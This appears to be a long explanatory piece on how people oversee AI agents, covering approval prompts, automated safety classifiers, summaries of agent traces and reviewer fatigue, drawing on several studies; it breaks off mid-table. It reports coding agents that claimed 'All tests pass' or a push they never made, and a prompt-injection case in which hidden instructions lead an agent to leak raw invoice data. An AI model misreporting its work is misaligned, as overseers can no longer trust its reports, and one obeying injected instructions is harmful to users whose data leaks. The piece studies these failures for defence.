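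This example applies the procedure to an agent that books a business trip for a clerk to approve. The action counts are invented. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can't reach the rest of the computer or the network.

| Action | Times per trip | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the trip folder | 6 | Run | Changes nothing |
| Search flight and hotel sites | 12 | Run | Changes nothing |
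| Save a fare comparison in the trip folder | 4 | Run | The folder keeps earlier versions |
| Place a free 24-hour hold on a fare | 1 | Run | Lapses by itself |
| Delete old drafts of the itinerary | 1 | Run, but move them to the recycle bin | Now reversible |
| Run a downloaded script to convert an invoice | 2 | Run in a sandbox | The clerk can't judge the code |
| Read the employee's private messages to find seat preferences | 1 | Refuse | Outside the task |
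| Enter passport details on the airline's site | 1 | Ask | Nobody can take the data back; the clerk can check the site and name |
| Email the itinerary to a client | 1 | Ask | Nobody can recall it; the clerk can check the recipient and dates |
| Pay for the flight | 1 | Ask | Costly to undo; the clerk can check the fare |

Asking about every action would produce 30 prompts per trip, and sorting the actions reduces that to three. A simpler rule, asking about everything except reading and searching, would produce 11 prompts and let the agent read the private messages without approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data. A rule based only on whether the agent reads or writes would let it read sensitive data as freely as any other data.

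Sorting has a price, because a harmful action in a category that looks safe will run without a prompt. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that still reach a person, *d*<sub>1</sub> the catch rate when the agent asks about everything, and *d*<sub>2</sub> the catch rate after sorting, the reviewer catches more harmful actions after sorting only if

*s* × *d*<sub>2</sub> > *d*<sub>1</sub>

If four of the five harmful actions in the earlier example still produce a prompt, a reviewer who caught 40% before would have to catch more than 50% of those four to stop more harmful actions than before. The difference between 17% and 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter runs of prompts could improve the reviewer's catch rate by that much.

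A more direct test found no gain from asking people to review fewer actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these overreached by going beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For another group, an AI model let eight of the required actions run and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for the participants to decide. This group had fewer prompts to read, and a higher share of them were for overreaching actions, yet it blocked 53.9% of those actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that reviewed everything.

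Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about sessions with hundreds. Some of the "overreach" was also harmless enough that people may have wanted it. For example, most participants in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Still, the experiment shows that choosing the right actions to ask about does not by itself make people refuse them.

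Sorting by type of action can also miss cases where a permitted action sends the wrong data. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. In their experiment, people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests.

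A restriction therefore has to follow the data. If a file draws on restricted records, the system should treat it as restricted until there is evidence that it isn't. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks files this way. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Alternatives to asking

An organisation can also avoid an approval prompt by deciding in some other way whether to allow an action, but someone or something still has to judge which actions are acceptable.

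| Alternative | Who makes the judgement instead | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted environment | Whoever sets the boundary | The boundary is too loose, or blocks work the task needs |
| Standing rules | The user, before seeing the case | The rule is too broad, or just says "ask" |
| Learned preferences | A model of the user's past choices | It learns habits the user would not defend |
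| Automated review | A model that assesses each action | It misreads what the user agreed to |

Restricted environments (sandboxes) work well for actions nobody needs to see, like the invoice script. But Anthropic describes them as high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Limiting the agent's permissions to those a task needs is also hard to automate. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports that one model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and another in 11%. These errors stop the agent's work, and users may respond by granting more permissions than they should.

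Standing rules let people decide once instead of repeatedly. In Yan's experiment, a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of overreach. Where participants chose "allow" or "never" instead, their rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they covered.

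Setting rules in advance looks better than deciding at the prompt, but participants chose which categories to settle in advance, and a "never" rule can also block actions the task needs. Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the group with the AI model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also depend on software that recognises what each tool does. When Yan tested a model for this job, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

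People also write rules to get rid of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, so in practice they allowed almost anything. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, so a hasty click permits less.

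An agent that learned users' preferences would spare them from writing rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. For each request, participants could always share, share this once, refuse this once, or never share. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task did not need. Participants overshared much more often than they withheld necessary data. When they wrongly believed data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

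The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it made only the predictions it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Accuracy was 66.9% for people with no history and 77.7% for those with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

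About 69% of the decisions in the test data were to share, so a system that granted every request would be right more often than the model was for a new user, but it would also grant every request the user wanted to refuse. The test used only "always" and "never" answers and left out the cases in which people wanted to be asked again, which may be the hardest to predict.

Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, even when they overshared. In daily use, the history would also contain approvals that people gave without reading. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that takes a simulated user's 95% approval rate as a sign that the user wants fewer check-ins, though it keeps stricter controls for security-sensitive files. A real user could approve requests at the same rate because of fatigue, and the system would then remove prompts the user should have read more carefully. For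 this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

### Letting a model review the actions

Automated review is now standard in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. File reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder run without review, and people can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops for the user.

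In Anthropic's original tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. With only 52 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the 17% miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

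In the example of 1,000 prompts with five harmful actions, auto mode at its original rates would block about four harmless actions and miss about one harmful one. At their catch rate, the paid testers would miss about four harmful actions. A careful expert might miss none, and Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

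Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

When the classifier missed an overstep, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" (the pull request) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, so the classifier has to guess what the user meant. Sending doubtful cases back to the user would address this only if the user reads them. In Yan's experiment, the AI model referred every overreaching action to participants, who approved 46% of them.

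### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each action and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions with no manual approval rises from about 20% for new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

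The data fit that reading but don't establish it. Users have more chances to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for approval, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. In a sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured how many errors users missed.

Interrupting also requires time to react. A traveller can stop an agent that is searching for flights to the wrong city, but a payment goes through in one click. Such actions still need an approval prompt, though they may be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls customers' agents make through its API are irreversible. But the estimate relies on Claude classifying each call individually, and a call that looks reversible on its own may complete an irreversible action.

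## Choosing what to show the reviewer and what to ask of them

An approval prompt for a payment helps only if the person reading it can tell a good payment from a bad one. The obvious way to help them is to show more of the agent's work, usually as a trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people find errors using traces, then tried to build something better. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that controls a web browser, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

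### What people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could read the trace and screenshots, edit the plan, and take over the browser. Among runs without technical faults or timeouts, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task, and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

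These figures measure the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how often people caught the agent's errors. The individual failures are more informative. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained two. In most of the failed recipe runs, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section. In six of the aquarium runs, it could not find the youth ticket price and estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

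Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Some also noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

### How a reasonable process hides a guess

The aquarium task concerned two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who would visit four times in a year. The youth price used in the calculation is a guess, and each dollar of error in it changes the answer by four dollars. A summary of the agent's process might list the steps as looking up the day and pass prices, multiplying the day prices by four, and subtracting. Every step is sensible and the arithmetic may be perfect, so a reviewer who asks "Is this how I would have done it?" will probably accept the answer despite the guess.

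A list of what the answer depends on makes the guess much easier to see. This one is an illustration that combines problems from different participants' runs:

| What the answer depends on | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Requirement: day price for an adult | Found it |
| Requirement: day price for a five-year-old | Did not find it; used an estimate |
| Requirement: price of annual passes for this family | Found it |
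| Requirement: four visits | Used four |
| Assumption: where the family lives | Outside Washington State, so no resident prices |
| Assumption: when they will visit | Used one day's prices, although prices change daily |

The last two lines are assumptions the agent had to make rather than outright errors, since only the user knows what is right. The three participants who noticed that prices changed daily each wanted a different calculation, one using the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Only two participants noticed the residency assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

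### Comparing three summaries

In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They used three kinds of summary, with the full trace still available beside each:

- a flowchart of the agent's actions;
- a citation display, which explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements, ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions.

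| Display | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Average time on wrong outputs | Accuracy on correct outputs | Average time on correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 92% | 320 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds | 83% | 574 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds | 100% | 492 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which shows little except the process, had the lowest accuracy on wrong outputs. This fits the aquarium example, but the comparison is rough because each display came with its own three tasks, and the specification's errors may have been easier to catch. "Insufficient information" also counted as correct for both wrong outputs in the citation display's tasks, but for only one of the two in each other display's tasks.

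The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the specification. They would be wider if they accounted for the same people making several judgements.

The specification also took the longest. Participants using it went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Some found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done. It may have helped partly because it led people to look at the evidence.

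On average, participants liked the specification most and the plain trace least. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the plain trace came first because of its detail. People may therefore ask for a full trace even though they don't want to read it.

### Faster, more confident, and no better at finding errors

The third study tested an interface that combined the trace with a specification. Each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text, screenshot or website, and an icon showed whether a requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace, with a soft limit of five minutes each. Half of the answers were wrong.

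| Measure | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. For two separate sets of results, it is

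*g* = (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>plain</sub>)/*s* × (1 − 3/(4*f* − 1))

Here *M* is an average, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, and *f* is the total number of results minus two. The time difference was −41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives a ratio of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. If the times followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen catch with the new interface would be faster than one with the plain trace about two times in three. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

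With 12 people, these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show that the interface had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, an experiment with two separate groups would need about 485 people in each. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The time and confidence results also compare only the answers that participants happened to get right or wrong, and the questions behind those answers may have differed in difficulty.

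Still, the new interface did not seem to improve the catch rate, since the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small difference in overall accuracy came from two correct answers that they rejected when using the plain trace. With the new interface, they were also more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23).

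The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick, which made the mistake look more official. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and could miss an error elsewhere. A list of requirements would expose the guessed youth price only if the ticks were based on something other than the agent's account.

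Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, because people who redo the task depend less on how the interface presents it.

### Why showing the reasoning does not solve the problem

An agent could instead show its full reasoning, so that people see why it acted as well as what it did. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining Too Much?* with 559 people, who worked on ten problems like those in the American law school admission test with a language model's help. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary beside the answer.

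Fernandes and colleagues found that the summary raised people's trust in the model but found no improvement in performance over the answer alone. Pu and colleagues summarise the study as showing that verbose reasoning traces can make people perform worse and leave their self-assessment uncalibrated. *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, 2026), a poster on the study, concludes that traces can change how well people perform without making them better at monitoring themselves. The study used short logic problems, so the size of the effects may differ for agents. But if reading one chain of reasoning does not help people judge their own performance, there is little reason to expect that reading a trace with dozens of steps will.

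Long reasoning is also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants compared several kinds of reasoning traces. They rated the verbose traces from the reasoning model R1 as the hardest to interpret and gave them the highest NASA-TLX scores for mental demand, effort and frustration. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had trouble following traces that doubled back to correct themselves or jumped between steps. Some checked the reasoning against a web search or their own knowledge instead.

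### What an agent's own account can tell a reviewer

A more basic problem with even a short, readable account is that the agent wrote it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 real sessions. The software running the agents had logged each tool call automatically, so the log did not depend on the agents' own descriptions.

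The final reports referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a language model's reconstructions of the action types from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete when developers later changed or removed the agent's code than when they left it alone, so an incomplete report gives little warning that the code will be changed or removed.

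Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair = *C*(report, plan) − *C*(report, log)

where *C* is the share of the report's steps that also appear in the other record in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads and changes the file but never runs the tests, then reports having done all three. The report matches the whole plan but only two-thirds of the log, so the repair score is +0.33.

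The median score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take as a sign that reports drift back toward the abandoned plan. Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the score can't be above zero.

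One agent reported "All tests pass" though it had only searched through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command. A reviewer could have caught both false claims by checking them against the log.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, but this did not predict whether developers later changed the code. Developers can correct only what they notice, so this comparison may miss defects they overlooked.

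Asking the agent to explain itself has limits too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, which shows that the reasoning affected the output, but when asked, the models systematically failed to mention the hints' influence.

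An agent's account is therefore useful as a list of claims to test. The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the claim:

| The agent's claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| "I emailed the itinerary." | The sent message or the logged action |
| "All tests pass." | A logged test run, with its results |
| "I changed nothing else." | The complete log, or a comparison of the files before and after |
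| "No cheaper fare includes a suitcase." | A search that covers those fares |
| "I chose this fare because it was the best value." | The alternatives can show whether it was good value, but not whether that was the agent's reason |

### Making people think before they see the answer

Better evidence does not help people who don't look at it. Cognitive forcing is a way of making them think at the moment of decision. It comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted it to AI advice in an influential experiment with 199 people.

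Participants looked at photos of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these versions also told them when the AI was unsure. The three forcing versions made participants decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it.

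| Measure | Ordinary AI advice | Advice with forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 2.86 | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.13 |

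The three forcing versions reduced overreliance but did not remove it, since people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing did not make the task feel harder. People found the system more complex, but their preference for ordinary advice was too small to be statistically significant. The more people liked a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to choose between designs. The differences between the three forcing versions were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

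Forcing did not improve overall accuracy because people also became less willing to follow good advice, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The averages in the table imply that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, forcing would help only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about one in 40. Forcing therefore suits payments and deletions better than routine edits.

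The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to get the full decision right, including the replacement (from 2% to 11% correct). The gain for the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

A gentler method is to leave part of the explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, though results depended on the difficulty of the task and on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The meal experiment's findings on effort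 and preference may not apply to partial explanations, because completing an explanation is different work from waiting for one or deciding first.

It is also unclear how long these effects last, because researchers have mostly tested such methods within single sessions (De Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). A 30-second wait might make a person think the first time but no longer do so by the fiftieth.

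### Choosing a question worth answering

It is usually impractical for reviewers to work out the whole answer before seeing the agent's. A traveller who has to find a flight before seeing the agent's choice gains little from using the agent. But the traveller can first decide on one property of a good answer, such as the luggage it should include, and then check the agent's choice against it.

The reviewer can also name one specific way the result might be wrong. In the programming experiment described earlier, most failures happened before anyone had examined a risk specific to the task. Asking the reviewer for such a risk is similar to the medical practice of ruling out an alternative, but no experiment described here tested whether it helps reviewers catch more of an agent's errors.

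The reviewer then needs a test that would give a different result if that error were present. One such test can be more useful than several routine ones. As an invented example, suppose 10% of bookings have the wrong luggage allowance and correct bookings pass every check. If a wrong booking passes a generic check of names and dates 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a luggage error from 10% to 9.5%. If a wrong booking passes a check of the fare conditions 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%.

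Reviewers also need to see options the agent did not choose. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing because it still explains only the machine's recommendation and gives people little help with the alternatives. One participant in the study of the three displays also complained that reviewers can check only the agent's own path, even though the web has many other sources.

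### Using a second AI as a critic

A second AI could look for errors and suggest what to check. A participant in *When the Chain Breaks* asked for a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors". This could spare people the worst part of reviewing a long trace, but the second AI makes mistakes too.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether agents' claims matched their logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, but only 36% were supported when checked by hand. The model rejected only 26 of the 63 unsupported claims, and wrongly rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones. The sample covered only claims that simpler matching rules could not settle, in proportions based on the model's verdicts, so it was not representative of all claims. The model also came from the same family as most of the agents, and other research has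 found that models can favour their own output. Some AI reviewers do much better, such as those that caught nearly all the planted defects in the astrophysics test described earlier.

A critic can also change how carefully people look. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors alone, and a critic flags 40% of them. If the reviewer acts on 60% of the correct flags and still finds 40% of the unflagged errors, the total catch rate is

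0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

If the reviewer becomes less careful when the critic raises no objection, and finds only 20% of the unflagged errors, the total share of errors found falls to 36%, which is worse than having no critic. These numbers are invented, but the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study give reason to worry that reviewers would relax in this way.

A critic should name a specific problem and link to the evidence. The reviewer should see its objection after making a first judgement. When the critic finds nothing, the screen should not show a reassuring tick. Giving the critic the log and the original web pages also helps, because a critic that sees only the agent's report will probably miss whatever the report leaves out.

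### Redesigning one approval screen

Suppose the agent is about to pay for the flight to Lisbon. The original prompt reads "Allow the agent to pay £143 to the airline?" and has the buttons "Allow", "Always allow" and "Refuse". A traveller can't tell from this that the fare excludes a cabin suitcase.

The new screen first shows the traveller's request and one question, and the rest after they answer. It does not reopen the whole plan for editing. In the experiment described earlier, such editing took considerable effort and made some correct plans worse.

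| Element | What the traveller sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Lisbon, Thursday to Sunday, under £200, cabin suitcase" | Half the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study said they relied heavily on the requirements |
| One question before the agent's assessment | "Which bags does this fare include?", with a link to that line of the airline's conditions and a "Can't tell" option | Forcing people to think reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and a specific test can reveal what a generic one misses |
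| Status of each requirement | Dates and price: shown on the airline's page. Suitcase: not confirmed | A tick based on the agent's word can make people more confident in a wrong answer |
| One or two assumptions | "Chose the lowest fare without comparing luggage" | Participants used assumptions to find errors, while users of the tool built by Pu and colleagues found suggestions too far ahead of the current decision demanding |
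| An alternative | "Same flight with a cabin suitcase: £171" | People need information about options the agent did not choose |
| An objection from a second AI, if it has one | "The fare conditions list only a small bag", with the source | People can test a specific objection, but may relax if they see general approval |
| The agent's report and full log | Closed, with links from each claim to the action behind it | Reports leave out most actions, and people want an overview they can open for detail |
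| Buttons | "Pay £143", "Choose the £171 fare", "Stop" | Four participants in the first study wanted choices beyond accepting or rejecting |

The system should usually ask about the requirement with the weakest evidence, but sometimes ask about one that looks fine. If it always asks about luggage, the traveller may stop checking the dates.

The direct link also makes the check faster. If it cuts the reading time from three minutes to 30 seconds without making the check less accurate, the check is worthwhile even if only about one booking in 324 has a luggage error, instead of one in 54.

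There is a reason for each element, but nobody has tested the elements together, and the interface in the third study also looked like an improvement in theory. A company could compare the old and new screens using planted errors, including some in the status list, such as wrongly showing that the fare includes a suitcase. If travellers catch fewer of the status list errors with the new screen than with the old one, the company should remove the list, even if travellers like it.

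## Setting how much review one person carries

A good approval screen makes each check quicker, but an employer still has to decide how much checking to give each person. A reviewer may run out of attention within the hour and out of time within the week. The skill that review depends on may also fade over a year in which the agent does all the work.

### Within a session

Verification fatigue is the tiredness that builds up as a person repeatedly checks an AI's work, and approval fatigue is one form of it. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a paper by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang on AI coding assistants, credits the paper with isolating the effects of the interface, measuring a hidden burden of verification, and connecting that burden to stress and fatigue. This supports treating verification as work in its own right, but an employer can't determine from a link to fatigue when a reviewer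 should stop.

Giving the reviewer an AI assistant may not lighten the load either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had AI help to understand code had a higher workload than people without it, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they still had to understand the code, and also had to manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding. People who knew the programming language well read more efficiently on their own, but using the AI took as much extra attention for them as for others. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that an assistant lets each reviewer take on more, or that senior staff avoid the extra load.

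Engagement can also fall within a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers at a company in the Philippines, with experience ranging from less than a year to more than ten. Each had a coding agent write a script that finds an Excel workbook with a "dashboard" sheet and copies data from it into a new workbook, with no time limit. Afterwards, they answered questions about the script without access to it.

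All four worked hard at the planning stage, and three read the agent's plan closely. While the agent wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. Another said of the text the agent had produced, "I'm not reading all of that". Once the Excel file looked right, nobody changed the code. None could say how many functions the script had, only two could explain what the first function did, and only two felt confident that the code could handle unusual cases.

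Four people doing one task are too few to establish a general decline, and a good reviewer might well forget how many functions a script has. The engineers also had more to read when the agent was running than when they reviewed its plan, so they may have been overwhelmed rather than tired. One of them noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept prompting the agent until it fixed them, which suggests that attention can return when something looks wrong. If the volume of text is the problem, shortening the trace will help more than a rest break.

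An organisation can set session length by comparing catch rates early and late in a session, as described earlier, and ending sessions before the rate falls. Until it has those figures, 20 minutes of difficult judgements at a stretch is a cautious starting point, because programmers in the pilot by Kaufman and colleagues began to lose attention after roughly that long.

### How developers get through a week of reviewing

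Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week for work. They oversaw agents in four ways:

- setting limits beforehand, for example by listing things the agent must never delete;
- planning the task with the agent, sometimes writing the crucial piece of code themselves;
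- watching the agent work, which they rarely did;
- reviewing the result, which they discussed most.

The developers often split large tasks into small ones to make each result easier to test and review. This is probably also why they seldom watched the agent work, since it finished each small task quickly.

Two things slowed their reviews. They had not written the code, so they understood it less well, and one spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Work that needs three corrections can therefore need four reviews, and an estimate that allows for one will be far too low.

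To keep up, they took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, and evidence from earlier studies suggests where each can fail.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the plan | Coding agents in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed abandoned about 28% of their planned steps |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the required checks, and participants left 43 of 71 unfixed |
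| Skim outputs and summaries | Agents' final reports referred to only 9.4% of their actions |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer may not recognise an error even after reading every line |

One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents can also agree because they misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

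Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is clearly true of some. Several developers let agents run freely on prototypes, while one approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system. But an organisation's records show both skimmed and carefully read changes as "reviewed". It would do better to agree openly on which shortcuts are acceptable for which kinds of work.

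These findings rely on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same technology company as the researchers. The developers were also experienced, had generous budgets for AI, and mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end, or require developers to watch the agents as they work, which this group avoided.

Being accountable for the result can make people review it more carefully instead of taking shortcuts. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one developer said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". The developer also found that AI had not eased their cognitive load and that they had to work harder. Holding reviewers accountable without giving them more time may therefore produce careful reviews for a while but exhaust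 the reviewers.

### When one company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

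Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests by April 2026 as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. But reviewers had to handle all of the extra pull requests, whatever the cause.

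| | Before | By the end |
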